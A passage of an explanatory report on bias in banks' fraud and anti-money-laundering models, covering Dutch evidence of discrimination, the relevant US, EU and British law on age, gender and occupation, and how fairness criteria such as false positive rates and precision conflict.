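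But the survey covered all contact with banks, and many of the incidents had nothing to do with crime. One in five concerned a mortgage, and 13% concerned questions about a transaction. The complaints about age that Hollander and Van Werkhooven quote include one from a 70-year-old who couldn't get a bridging loan and one from a student who couldn't get a credit card. People who named age more often reported being refused, while those who named migration background more often reported excessive checks. The breakdown by age is also doubtful, since every age group has a rate of 3% or 4%, and these can't average out to the overall 4.9%.

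Dutch banks blocked and then closed 5,267 accounts under fraud rules in 2023, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgang aanpak ervaren discriminatie door banken* (2024), a letter from the finance minister to parliament. People aged 18 to 24 held 1,572 of these accounts, or 30%, which is well above their share of the adult population. Minors held another 240. This fits the British records of young money mules. It doesn't show that innocent young people fare worse, because the letter doesn't give the number of mistaken closures. The letter also has no breakdown by gender.

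The clearest evidence on occupation concerns its overlap with origin. The Algemene Rekenkamer found that foreign-sounding names were especially common in reports about people working in health and social care, prostitution, car dealing, transport, trade and gambling, and less common in reports about crypto trading. A model trained on such reports could pick up differences by origin through a customer's occupation, even if the bank had removed nationality from the data.

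None of these inquiries gives any bank's false positive rate by age or gender. The closest evidence comes from *FairGBM* and *TimeSHAP*, which report age gaps in false alarms for unnamed banks' models but no comparable results for gender.

A bank that receives few complaints about age can't assume that its model makes few errors. In the 2025 survey, only 15% of the people who reported discrimination or were unsure about it had complained to the bank, and 7% had gone to another organisation. *Tegengaan van discriminatie door banken* (2026), a study of five banks by the Dutch conduct regulator AFM, concluded that discrimination is hard to detect, partly because the people affected rarely complain and partly because there are few objective standards for judging it.

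### Rules, staff, policies and models

The most clearly documented harms come from legal rules. Sanctions law led to ING's name checks and to its demand that Russian and Belarusian customers with more than €100,000 prove their right of residence. NL Times' *ING accused of discrimination for verification checks on Russian, Belarusian clients* (2022) reports that customers who did not comply could no longer move money between their savings and current accounts. In Kifid's *Uitspraak 2025-0565* (2025), another ING customer sought damages for a temporary block under the EU sanctions rules and lost. A better model would remove these burdens only if the law let the bank use it instead of the rules.

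Other harms come from a bank's policy or an employee's judgement. In one of the auditors' fictional cases, a bank closes a Protestant church's account because it no longer wants churches as customers. In another, a man explains after an alert that his cash deposits were wedding presents. The employee who assesses his explanation accepts that such gifts are normal in his culture, but the bank reports him anyway because it can't rule out money laundering.

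Recent American cases suggest that policy can also lead banks to close accounts or limit services. *As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown* (Berry, 2026) reports that more than 20,000 consumers had their accounts abruptly closed within a few months. Experts believe the banks were responding to the Trump administration's immigration policies. The total doesn't show how many closures were mistakes or whether a model played any part. *Top US Banks Had Policies That Could Restrict Customers* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, reviewed nearly 100,000 complaints and found that the nine largest national banks had policies or practices that may have limited services because of customers' political or religious views.

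Models probably played a small part in the Dutch cases. In late 2024, according to Ministerie van Financiën, the banks' association said its members made only very limited use of AI and machine learning. The central bank told the ministry that banks did use AI and algorithms, somewhat reluctantly, to prevent fraud and combat money laundering. The Dutch findings are therefore poor evidence of how models behave, but better evidence of what a model might learn from a bank's past reports.

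Banks may also underestimate this risk. DNB's *Discriminatie Bewust Tegengaan* (2025) draws on questionnaires that 26 banks and 13 payment firms completed about their policies. It most often criticised the banks for paying too little attention to indirect discrimination. Many looked for discrimination risks in customer contact and human judgement, although an algorithm's design or data can also disadvantage a group. Slightly under half of the banks had not yet taken any measures based on their risk analyses.

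### The banks' reply

Banks answer that the law obliges them to look for crime and punishes them when they fail. ING paid €775 million in 2018 to settle a case over its money-laundering controls, and ABN AMRO paid €480 million in 2021. DNB (2026) has since also fined ABN AMRO, which accepted the findings. The eight banks whose supervision the auditors studied had the equivalent of about 13,000 full-time staff working to combat money laundering in 2024. An estimated €15 billion to €20 billion is laundered in the Netherlands each year, part of it taken from people who lost their savings to fraud.

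The penalties push banks towards checking too much. A missed launderer can cost a bank hundreds of millions, while a needless questionnaire takes some staff time and may lose it a customer. The Algemene Rekenkamer found that the central bank's demands for improvement had in practice led to strict checks that were not based on risk. In *Vragen van de leden Inge van Dijk en Straatman* (Van Dijk, Straatman and Heinen, 2026), a set of parliamentary questions and answers, finance minister Heinen defends the clean-up programmes as necessary because many banks did not have the basics in order, but concedes that banks still ask some customers unnecessary questions.

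This pressure explains why banks check so many people, but not how they choose them. Restaurants and bars carry a higher laundering risk because they handle so much cash. Yet 70% of the 149 owners the auditors interviewed said their bank had never checked them, and most of the rest had only needed to give a short explanation. Mosques and migrant churches faced much heavier checks, and the auditors could not attribute the difference in treatment between them and other churches to risk. At least one Dutch bank has accepted part of the criticism. In May 2025 it apologised and promised to ask fewer questions, as Dutch News (2025) reports, and acknowledged that it had overlooked customs such as using cash during religious holidays.

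Victims' losses are a good reason to hold a suspicious payment for a day, since the delay is short and may save the customer's money, but a much weaker reason to close someone's account over €153 from relatives. Van Praag argues in Erasmus School of Law's *Disproportionate checks for people with foreign names* that sanctions checks bother too many people for the number they catch. Whether a particular fraud model does the same depends on how many criminals it catches, how many innocent people it flags, and what the bank then does to them.

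## What the law allows

Whether a bank may give a fraud model its customers' ages depends on the country and what the model is used for. American law is much stricter about lending than about screening payments for crime. European and British law cover both activities, but are far more lenient about age than about gender. Occupation is not a protected attribute under the main equality laws in any of these places, so a bank may use it unless doing so puts a protected group at a disadvantage without good reason.

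In outline, these are the rules in late 2026:

| | Age as an input | Gender as an input | Neutral model with unequal results |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, credit | Allowed in a sound credit score, but not against people aged 62 or over | Prohibited | Lawful under the federal regulation since July 2026, though lawsuits are pending and some states differ |
| US, accounts without credit, and crime detection | No general federal ban | No general federal ban | No general federal ban |
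| EU, consumer credit | Needs objective justification | Prohibited | Needs justification |
| EU, payment accounts | Discrimination prohibited; room for justification unsettled | Prohibited | Needs justification |
| EU, other crime detection | Mostly national law | Prohibited if it leads to worse treatment | Needs justification for sex and ethnic origin |
| Great Britain | Allowed if the risk information is relevant and reliable | Prohibited if it leads to worse treatment | Exempt for age; needs justification for sex |

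### Credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 at first covered only sex and marital status. Congress added age, race, colour, religion and national origin in 1976. The Act, as reproduced in OpenJurist's *15 U.S.C. § 1691*, prohibits creditors from discriminating on these grounds in any aspect of a credit transaction.

The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes and last amended in July 2026. Its *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* bars a creditor from considering sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, unless another law permits or requires it. A credit model therefore can't use gender as an input, however well it predicts default.

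A separate exception lets a creditor use age as a predictive variable in a credit scoring system that is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", as long as the system does not assign a negative value to the age of anyone aged 62 or over. Under the definitions in Lexaris' *12 CFR Part 1002*, the creditor must design such a system to evaluate creditworthiness and base it on a comparison of creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period. The creditor must also validate the system by accepted statistical methods and revalidate it periodically.

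Suppose a scorecard gives 10 points to applicants under 30, 25 points to those aged 30 to 49, and 30 points to those aged 50 to 61. The lender's data show that people aged 62 and over repay about as well as people in their thirties, which would earn them 25 points. The lender must give them at least 30, because it may not score them below the most favoured younger group. Applicants under 30 have no such protection and may lose points for their age if the statistics support it.

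A machine-learning model is harder to check against this rule. In boosted trees, age can raise one 65-year-old's score and lower another's, depending on the other inputs. The regulation's examples are about points and scorecards, and they refer to elderly applicants "as a class". They don't settle whether a lender must also make sure that age never counts against an individual older applicant.

The rules on age are stricter when a person makes the decision. A loan officer may consider age only to assess something else that bears on creditworthiness, such as whether an applicant's income will last until the loan is repaid. Under the CFPB's commentary, for example, a creditor may not reject an applicant for being 60.

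### Is a fraud check part of a credit transaction?

Regulation B defines a credit transaction as every aspect of an applicant's dealings with a creditor over an application or an existing loan, and specifically includes "investigation procedures". This seems to cover a fraud check on a loan or card application. It would also seem to cover a check on the online accounts that Jesus and colleagues describe, if a bank offered them in the United States, because they come with a credit line. There appears to be no ruling or official guidance, so this reading rests on the regulation's wording.

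If the regulation applies, the model cannot use gender. Whether it can use age depends on whether a fraud score evaluates creditworthiness. A lender can argue that it does, because someone who applies under a stolen identity does not intend to repay, and the regulation counts reducing bad debt among a scoring system's legitimate purposes. The lender could then use age under an exception to the general ban on age discrimination, but not against applicants aged 62 or over. The opposing argument is that the exception covers only systems built by comparing good and bad borrowers, whereas a fraud model compares honest applicants with impostors. If that is right, treating any adult applicant less favourably because of age breaks the general ban.

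A model that rates a 67-year-old as more suspicious because of her age is unlawful on either reading. Evidence that thieves prefer older people's identities would not help the lender, because the value assigned to an older applicant's age also counts as negative if it is lower than the value assigned to the most favoured younger group. The published account-opening research divides applicants at 50, so a lender that had equalised false alarms between applicants under and over 50 would still need to check the effect on people over 62.

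The ban on discrimination still applies after the bank has granted credit. The definition of a credit transaction includes changing or ending an existing loan, so it presumably also covers a fraud model that blocks a credit card. Customers are generally entitled to specific reasons when the bank cancels their card, but usually not when the card is declined in a shop, because Lexaris' text excludes most refusals at the point of sale from the "adverse actions" that a creditor must explain. This exclusion doesn't make it lawful to refuse a payment because of the customer's sex.

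### The 2026 rule on disparate impact

For almost fifty years, Regulation B included an "effects test" that prohibited disparate impact, so a US lender could break federal rules with a model that used no protected attribute. The test dated from 1977, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which opposes its removal. NCLC traces the removal to a presidential order of April 2025 that told agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their rules and enforcement.

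The CFPB issued the new rule on 22 April 2026, and it took effect on 21 July. Regulation B now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for an effects test. Using a neutral feature remains unlawful if it works as a proxy "designed or applied with the intention" of advantaging or disadvantaging people because of a protected characteristic. A lender breaks the rule if it adds "receives a pension" to its model in order to turn away older applicants, but not if it adds the feature because it predicts fraud and then finds that older applicants do worse.

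The CFPB's legal argument is based on the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* explains that the Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act and the law against age discrimination in employment. The CFPB found no comparable language about effects in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and concluded that the old test had relied entirely on the Act's legislative history. However, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Fair Lending Model* that courts have consistently read the Act as prohibiting disparate impact, and that changing the regulation does not settle what the statute means.

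Federal supervision changed before the rule did. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the CFPB told Congress in the spring that it had stopped using disparate impact and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) therefore predicts that the change will matter most for credit cards, personal loans and car finance. These are also the products most similar to those in the account-opening research. The Act doesn't list age as a protected characteristic, so it doesn't provide for disparate-impact claims based on age, even against mortgage lenders.

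State law is the other constraint. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states that keep strict rules. Massachusetts has already applied its rules to a model. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million, without admitting wrongdoing, after the state's attorney general alleged that the company's automated underwriting put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports that the association has asked a federal court to strike down the rule. The association argues that lenders could comply only by making race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids.

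Two lawsuits challenge the federal rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington, D.C., in May 2026, but did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027 and expects the case to reach the Supreme Court, whose conservative majority may well agree with the CFPB. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit on 29 October, according to their lawyers' announcement, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

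A lender that stops testing for unequal results takes some risk. The Act protects creditors who follow a CFPB regulation in good faith, even if a court later strikes the regulation down, but this protection does not cover claims under state law. Customers have five years to sue under the federal Act, so a model built in 2026 could come before a court under a different administration.

### Accounts and crime detection outside credit

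Regulation B defines credit as the right to defer payment. An account that holds only the customer's own money is not credit, so the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover a fraud check on someone who opens one, a hold on a debit payment, or a model that scores such accounts for money-mule activity. The CFPB tried to close this gap in 2022 by telling its examiners to treat discrimination in any financial product as an unfair practice, but a federal court in Texas set that policy aside in 2023.

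No other federal statute generally bans banks from discriminating against depositors by age or sex. An older civil-rights law prohibits intentional racial discrimination in all kinds of contracts. State laws fill part of the gap. California's Unruh Act, for example, prohibits businesses from discriminating by sex, though a customer usually has to prove that the discrimination was intentional.

Anti-money-laundering rules require American banks to record each customer's date of birth and build a risk profile, but not to treat age or sex as a risk factor. A model that uses gender to detect money mules may be lawful for debit accounts but unlawful for credit cards, which are subject to credit discrimination law.

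### Gender and ethnic origin in the European Union

EU law does not make that distinction for gender. Directive 2004/113 requires equal treatment of women and men in access to goods and services available to the public, and it has no exception for fraud or money-laundering checks. A bank cannot justify direct discrimination with statistics. The directive does allow single-sex services, such as women's shelters, where there is a legitimate reason.

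Insurers originally had an exception that let them charge men and women different premiums if accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. A Belgian consumer association, Test-Achats, challenged it, and in 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck it down with effect from 21 December 2012, reasoning that an exception with no time limit defeated the directive's purpose. The judgment was about insurance prices, but it makes a fraud model with gender as an input very hard to defend. If accurate actuarial data can't justify charging men more for car insurance, an average difference in fraud rates is a poor reason to delay their payments.

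After the judgment, the European Commission issued guidelines that still allow insurers to use factors that correlate with sex, provided they are risk factors in their own right. The Commission's example was engine size, which insurers may use even though more men drive powerful cars. A bank could defend its use of occupation in the same way, but it would have to pass the test for indirect discrimination. Under that test, a neutral practice that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage is lawful only if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

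Suppose a model that uses occupation catches 670 fraudsters, but flags 6% of innocent women and only 3% of innocent men because it rates care workers, most of whom are women, as high-risk. Preventing fraud is a legitimate aim and the model serves it, so the dispute would be over necessity. The bank would have trouble showing that it needed occupation if the model could catch 665 fraudsters without it, with nearly equal false-alarm rates for women and men. Its case would be much stronger if dropping occupation reduced the catch to 400.

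Fraud prevention was also at issue in a 2015 case on ethnic discrimination, which a separate directive covers. The electricity company CHEZ had mounted the meters in a mainly Roma district of a Bulgarian town six or seven metres up, out of customers' reach, because of tampering, while in other districts it put them at about 1.7 metres. The Court of Justice accepted that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim, but indicated that the measure appeared to go too far, since it stigmatised a whole district and kept honest people from reading their own meters. It also held that the practice would be direct discrimination if the company had adopted it because of the residents' ethnic origin. A bank that puts a postcode into its model because of its residents' ethnic origin would face the same objection.

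### The gap for age

EU law prohibits age discrimination at work, but not generally in the provision of goods and services. The Commission proposed a wider ban in 2008, but it needs the agreement of every member state and has been stuck ever since.

Two sets of banking rules partly fill the gap. The Payment Accounts Directive of 2014 prohibits banks from discriminating against consumers who apply for or use a payment account on any ground listed in Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including age. The new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026, has a similar rule for loans but expressly permits different conditions that are "duly justified by objective criteria". The rule on accounts has no such phrase. Courts would probably still accept a good enough reason for treating age groups differently, but little case law shows what would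 be good enough.

The rest depends on national law. Dutch equal-treatment laws, for instance, cover age discrimination at work but not in services, so they could not have helped the Dutch customers who said in the finance ministry's survey that age had affected their treatment. Finnish law covers age discrimination in services generally, and Finland has produced one of Europe's clearest decisions on a statistical model.

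### The Finnish credit-scoring decision

In 2015 the lender Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a Finnish man who was trying to buy building materials online. He had no record of missed payments, and the company had not examined his income. Its scoring system gave him points for his age, sex, mother tongue and place of residence, based on each group's default rate. Men scored lower than women, and Finnish speakers lower than Swedish speakers. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

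The Non-Discrimination Ombudsman took the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal, which ruled in March 2018 that the refusal was direct discrimination on several grounds. The tribunal accepted that a lender has to assess whether its customers can repay. But Finnish consumer law required the company to assess this customer's own finances, and it had judged him by how other people behaved. The tribunal prohibited the practice and backed the order with a conditional fine of €100,000.

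Under American law, the points for sex alone would have made the score unlawful. The points for age might have been lawful, since he was well under 62 and the regulation allows age in a sound scoring system. His place of residence would have been a neutral factor, which is unlawful under the 2026 rule only if the lender meant it as a proxy.

It is less clear how the tribunal would have ruled on a fraud check. Its strongest argument was that lending law requires an individual assessment, whereas anti-money-laundering law expressly requires banks to consider some group-level factors, such as a customer's line of business and country. That would help a bank defend the use of occupation, but not of sex or mother tongue, which the anti-money-laundering rules do not mention. The tribunal's objection is also weaker against a model that relies mostly on the customer's own payments, as OCBC's does,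 than against Svea's score, which included almost nothing that the applicant had done himself.

### Data protection and the AI Act

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how a bank may use a score, whatever the inputs. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing a loan clearly qualifies, and closing an account almost certainly does. A bank may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the customer, if the customer explicitly consents, or if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it. The regulation's preamble mentions fraud monitoring as something such a law could authorise.

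The Court of Justice gave Article 22 a wide scope in December 2023. A German woman whose loan application had failed asked the credit bureau SCHUFA how it had arrived at her score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and argued that only the bank made decisions. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to a firm that sells fraud scores, if banks turn away nearly everyone who scores badly. A bank can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve every refusal without looking at the case.

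In February 2025 the court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how such a system used their data. That case, against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month.

The GDPR does not prohibit the use of age, sex or occupation as model inputs. Its stricter rules for "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health, do not cover these three attributes, but data on them must still be accurate, relevant and fairly used. In 2019, Finland's data protection ombudsman relied on the GDPR when ordering Svea Ekonomi to stop automatically rejecting applicants for being above an age limit, because age alone does not indicate a person's ability to pay.

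The AI Act of 2024 classes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, which brings duties on data quality, documentation and human oversight, but it exempts systems "used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". A bank's money-laundering model does not evaluate creditworthiness and isn't elsewhere on the high-risk list, so those duties don't appear to apply to it either. A bank that feeds its fraud score into its loan decisions probably can't rely on the exemption for the combined system. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for systems that evaluate creditworthiness, so a bank needs to check the consolidated text for the current date.

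The exemption limits how banks can test fraud models for bias. Article 10(5) of the Act allows developers of high-risk systems to process special categories of data to find and correct bias, but only under strict safeguards and if other data isn't enough. This permission doesn't cover fraud models that aren't high-risk. A bank can still compare its false alarms by age and sex under the ordinary GDPR rules, but it has less legal room to check for bias by ethnic origin, where the Dutch evidence of harm is strongest. The Commission's 2025 proposal would extend the permission to other AI systems.

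### The anti-money-laundering regulation from 2027

Regulation 2024/1624, which applies from 10 July 2027, will replace much of the national law on what banks must check. Banks will have to record every customer's date of birth and nationality and, where necessary, find out their occupation. The regulation's list of risk variables includes the customer's business or professional activity and the countries involved. It does not include age or sex, but it is only indicative.

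Article 76 allows banks to automate decisions, including with AI, using the data they collected for their customer checks. A human must meaningfully review any decision to refuse or end a relationship, to refuse an occasional transaction, or to increase or reduce the checks on a customer. The customer may ask for an explanation and challenge the decision, except where it concerns a suspicious activity report. A bank that uses special categories of data must also avoid decisions that would lead to biased and discriminatory outcomes based on those data.

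Many risk-rating systems now provide less review than this. If a model moved a student from medium to high risk overnight, and so doubled the number of questions she gets, a person would have to review the change before it took effect. That review would probably not be required for an alert that only puts her case in an analyst's queue.

### Great Britain

The Equality Act 2010 prohibits discrimination in services, including banking, in England, Wales and Scotland. Northern Ireland has its own legislation. Schedule 3 of the Act makes an unusually wide exception for age, which covers anything a firm does in connection with a financial service, including banking, credit and payments. If the firm considers age when assessing risk, it must use information that is relevant to that risk and comes from a source on which it is reasonable to rely.

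A British bank could probably meet this test for a mule model by using its own confirmed cases, or recent Cifas figures on the ages of suspected mules. It would have more trouble with a model bought from Singapore, where older customers scored higher. The exception also covers neutral practices, so a customer can't avoid it by arguing that another feature put young people at a disadvantage.

The Payment Accounts Regulations 2015, which carried the EU rule on payment accounts into British law, prohibit banks from discriminating against consumers on grounds that include age, and they don't repeat the Equality Act's exception. A young person refused a payment account could try to rely on that difference.

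There is no comparable exception for sex. The leading judgment on statistical suspicion concerned ethnicity. In 2001 British immigration officers at Prague airport questioned Roma travellers longer and more sceptically than others, because Roma were more likely to claim asylum on arrival. The House of Lords held in 2004 that this was direct discrimination, even if the generalisation was true of the group, because each traveller was entitled to be treated as an individual. A model that raises a man's fraud score because men commit more fraud also judges an individual by a generalisation about his group.

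Indirect sex discrimination can be justified, as in the EU. The UK Supreme Court made such claims easier to bring in *Essop* (2017), when it held that claimants must show that a practice disadvantages their group but need not show why. A customer who obtained a model's false positive rates for men and women could therefore rely on a difference between them without explaining how the model produced it.

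British data-protection law has become more permissive than the EU's. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most significant automated decisions if the customer can obtain human intervention and contest the result. It keeps tighter limits for special categories of data.

### Risk duties against equality duties

Banks have to assess each customer's risk, which means distinguishing between people before anyone has proved anything against them. Their lawyers argue that this duty justifies the distinctions. Preventing crime is a legitimate aim in all these legal systems, and the penalties for weak controls are heavy. If age improves detection, a bank that leaves it out knowingly misses criminals. American banks can also point to their protection from civil liability for reporting suspicious activity.

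Lawyers for customers reply that a duty to assess risk does not require a bank to use any particular attribute. No anti-money-laundering law discussed here requires a bank to score age or sex. The European Banking Authority, which issues guidelines to EU banks, has told them that a risk-based approach does not require them to turn away whole categories of customers. The American protection covers the report, but not necessarily the loan refusal or account closure that goes with it.

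In the Dutch disputes described earlier, Rabobank won the one about a family's ties to Panama, and ING lost the one about its checks on foreign names. One difference is that the rules single out high-risk countries, but no rule makes a foreign name suspicious in itself.

Customers' lawyers have the stronger argument on gender, at least in Europe, because better detection cannot justify direct discrimination there. Banks start from a stronger position on occupation and country because the rules name both as factors to consider, but a bank must still justify the result if it falls more heavily on one sex or ethnic group. The answer is least clear for age. Where the law requires a justification, a bank that has never retrained its model without age has little evidence to offer a court, because it can't say how many more criminals it would miss.

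## Choosing a fairness criterion

Laws on indirect discrimination require a bank to justify a practice that burdens one group more than another, but they rarely specify how to measure the burden. A bank could compare groups by how often it flags people, how often it flags innocent people, or how much fraud it misses. A model can do well on one of these comparisons and badly on another, so the bank needs a reason for the comparison it chooses.

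### The main criteria

Each criterion compares two groups, such as customers under 50 and customers aged 50 or more. Within a group, TP is the number of fraudsters the model flags and FN is the number it misses. FP is the number of innocent people it flags, and TN is the number it does not flag. A model meets a criterion if the quantity in the table is the same for both groups. Researchers often use the names in brackets.

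| Criterion | Quantity to compare | Harm it tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Equal flag rates (demographic parity) | (TP + FP) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) | Extra checks on one group, justified or not |
| Equal true positive rates (equal opportunity) | TP / (TP + FN) | Missed fraud |
| Equal false positive rates (predictive equality) | FP / (FP + TN) | Refused accounts and blocked payments for innocent people |
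| Equalised odds | True positive rate and false positive rate | Missed fraud and wrongful refusals |
| Equal precision (predictive parity) | TP / (TP + FP) | Wasted investigations |
| Calibration | Share of fraudsters among customers with score s, for every s | Scores that overstate one group's risk |

*Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (2022) uses equal false positive rates as its fairness criterion for account opening because they prevent the bank from denying accounts to honest applicants in one group more often than in others.

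The true positive rate matters most to people who could lose money. *Evaluating Fairness in Transaction Fraud Models* (Kamalaruban, Drage and colleagues, 2024) also weights this rate by the size of each payment and calls the result the value detection rate. Suppose scammers target ten women and ten men, and the model stops eight scams in each group. The two missed scams against women are for €10,000 each, and all the others are for €500. The model protects 80% of the men's money but only 17% of the women's.

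If analysts confirm 20 of every 100 alerts about younger customers but only 5 of every 100 about older ones, precision is unequal, and on average the bank investigates older customers on weaker evidence.

Equal flag rates are hard to defend when one group actually commits more fraud. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, leaves them out of an analysis of criminal risk scores for a similar reason. However, a bank can calculate flag rates without knowing who was guilty, which is useful when the labels are unreliable.

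A model's scores are calibrated across groups if the same share of customers with a given score are fraudsters in each group. Ideally, 30% of customers who score 0.3 are fraudsters. Precision, the share of flagged customers who are fraudsters, can still differ between groups. Suppose half of the flagged younger customers score 0.6 and half score 0.2, while all the flagged older customers score 0.2. If the scores are accurate, precision is 40% for the younger group and 20% for the older one.

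### Why credit measures don't carry over

Lenders have tested their models for discrimination for decades, so their measures are an obvious place to start. Black and colleagues interviewed 35 people involved in American fair-lending work, who mentioned two measures in particular:

adverse impact ratio = approval rate of the protected group / approval rate of the comparison group

standardised mean difference = difference between the groups' average scores / standard deviation of the scores

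If a lender approves 20% of Black applicants and 25% of white applicants, the adverse impact ratio is 0.80. According to CRA's consultancy note *What Is disparate impact testing?* (2023), some practitioners look more closely at a model when the ratio is below 0.8 or 0.9, or when the standardised mean difference is above 0.3. Financial regulators have not set thresholds for either measure.

The 0.8 threshold comes from hiring guidelines that US federal agencies issued in 1978. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, explain that it was only a rule of thumb for deciding which employers to investigate, and that courts have generally refused to treat it as the legal test. The result also depends heavily on how selective the process is. An employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants fails,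 with a ratio of 0.75. An employer that hires 90% of white applicants and 73% of Black applicants passes, with a ratio of 0.81, although the gap is 17 percentage points.

Fraud models clear nearly everyone, so the ratio of clearance rates hides important differences. The model in the earlier example flagged innocent older people three times as often as innocent younger ones (10% against 3.3%). Yet it cleared 90% of the older group and 96.7% of the younger, a ratio of 0.93, which passes easily.

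The standardised mean difference has a similar weakness, because it compares average scores, while fraud flags depend on the highest ones. Suppose both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, and the averages differ by 0.3 standard deviations. A threshold that flags 50% of the lower-scoring group flags 62% of the higher-scoring group. A threshold that flags 1% of the lower-scoring group flags 2.1% of the higher-scoring group, about twice the rate.

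Lending and fraud decisions also affect people differently. A loan clearly benefits an applicant who can repay it, so lenders can reasonably start by comparing approval rates between groups. In payment fraud, neither outcome is clearly favourable, as Kamalaruban and colleagues point out. A flag may delay an innocent customer's rent or stop a scammer from taking a customer's savings, and the approval rate doesn't distinguish between the two. At account opening, the approval rate even treats approving an impostor as a favourable outcome.

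Credit lenders also have little experience testing for differences by age. One engineer told Black and colleagues that lenders tested mostly for differences by race and sex and had little interest in other characteristics, because they believed this testing satisfied regulators.

### Why a model can't meet every criterion

The conflict follows from the definitions. Take a group of N customers with a base rate of p. It contains pN fraudsters, and the model catches TPR × pN of them, where TPR is the true positive rate. Write PPV for precision. Each correct flag then comes with (1 − PPV) / PPV false ones. At a precision of 20%, for example, there are four false alarms for every fraudster caught. The model therefore raises TPR × pN × (1 − PPV) / PPV false alarms. Dividing by the (1 − p)N innocent customers gives the false positive rate:

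FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

Chouldechova used this relation to show that two groups with different base rates can't have equal precision, equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates all at once. Suppose 2% of younger customers and 0.5% of older ones are money mules. The model catches 60% of the mules in each group, with a precision of 20%. The false positive rates are:

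- younger customers: 0.02 / 0.98 × 0.8 / 0.2 × 0.6 = 4.9%
- older customers: 0.005 / 0.995 × 0.8 / 0.2 × 0.6 = 1.2%

With 10,000 customers in each group, the model flags 480 innocent younger people and 120 innocent older ones. Analysts find the alerts equally reliable for both groups, but an innocent younger customer is four times as likely to be flagged. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) notes that precision and true positive rates can both be equal across groups in this way, and advises practitioners to consider the gap in false positive rates before aiming for both.

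The bank could equalise a different pair of rates instead:

| Rates the bank equalises | Group | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate and precision | Younger | 60% | 4.9% | 20% |
| | Older | 60% | 1.2% | 20% |
| True and false positive rates (equalised odds) | Younger | 60% | 3.0% | 29% |
| | Older | 60% | 3.0% | 9% |
| False positive rate and precision | Younger | 15% | 1.2% | 20% |
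| | Older | 60% | 1.2% | 20% |

Equalised odds would mean that 91 of every 100 flagged older customers were innocent, against 71 of every 100 younger ones. Equalising false positive rates and precision would mean missing about 170 of the 200 young mules. A real model may not be able to achieve all these combinations. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) explains that a model can equalise false positive rates, false negative rates and precision together only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

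The conflict became widely known through COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a high-risk rating. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova showed that the two findings were compatible. Because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended, a rating that was equally reliable for both groups had to produce some difference in error rates.

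Using a separate threshold for each group can bring their error rates closer together, but it can also increase false alarms. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. At a common threshold, their false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%. Lowering the threshold for the second group raises its false positive rate to 26.9%, and the model then misses similar shares of real cases in both groups. The first group's false positive rate does not change, while the number of false alarms in the second group nearly triples. The published rates imply that precision in the second group falls from 68.5% to about 54%.

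A more accurate model makes the conflict less severe. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, prove that for any yes/no prediction whose scores are accurate for the population as a whole,

net calibration gap + net error gap = mean squared error × difference in group share

The two gaps are weighted averages of the differences between the groups. The last term compares a group's share of the fraudsters with its share of the innocent. In the mule example, younger customers make up 80% of the mules and 49.6% of everyone else, a difference of about 0.30. The bank can't change that figure, but halving the model's squared error would halve the total on the left. When Elzayn and Goldin tried standard fairness methods on the COMPAS data, reducing one gap tended to widen another, and the total grew as accuracy fell. However, the total is a net figure, so two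 large gaps in opposite directions can cancel.

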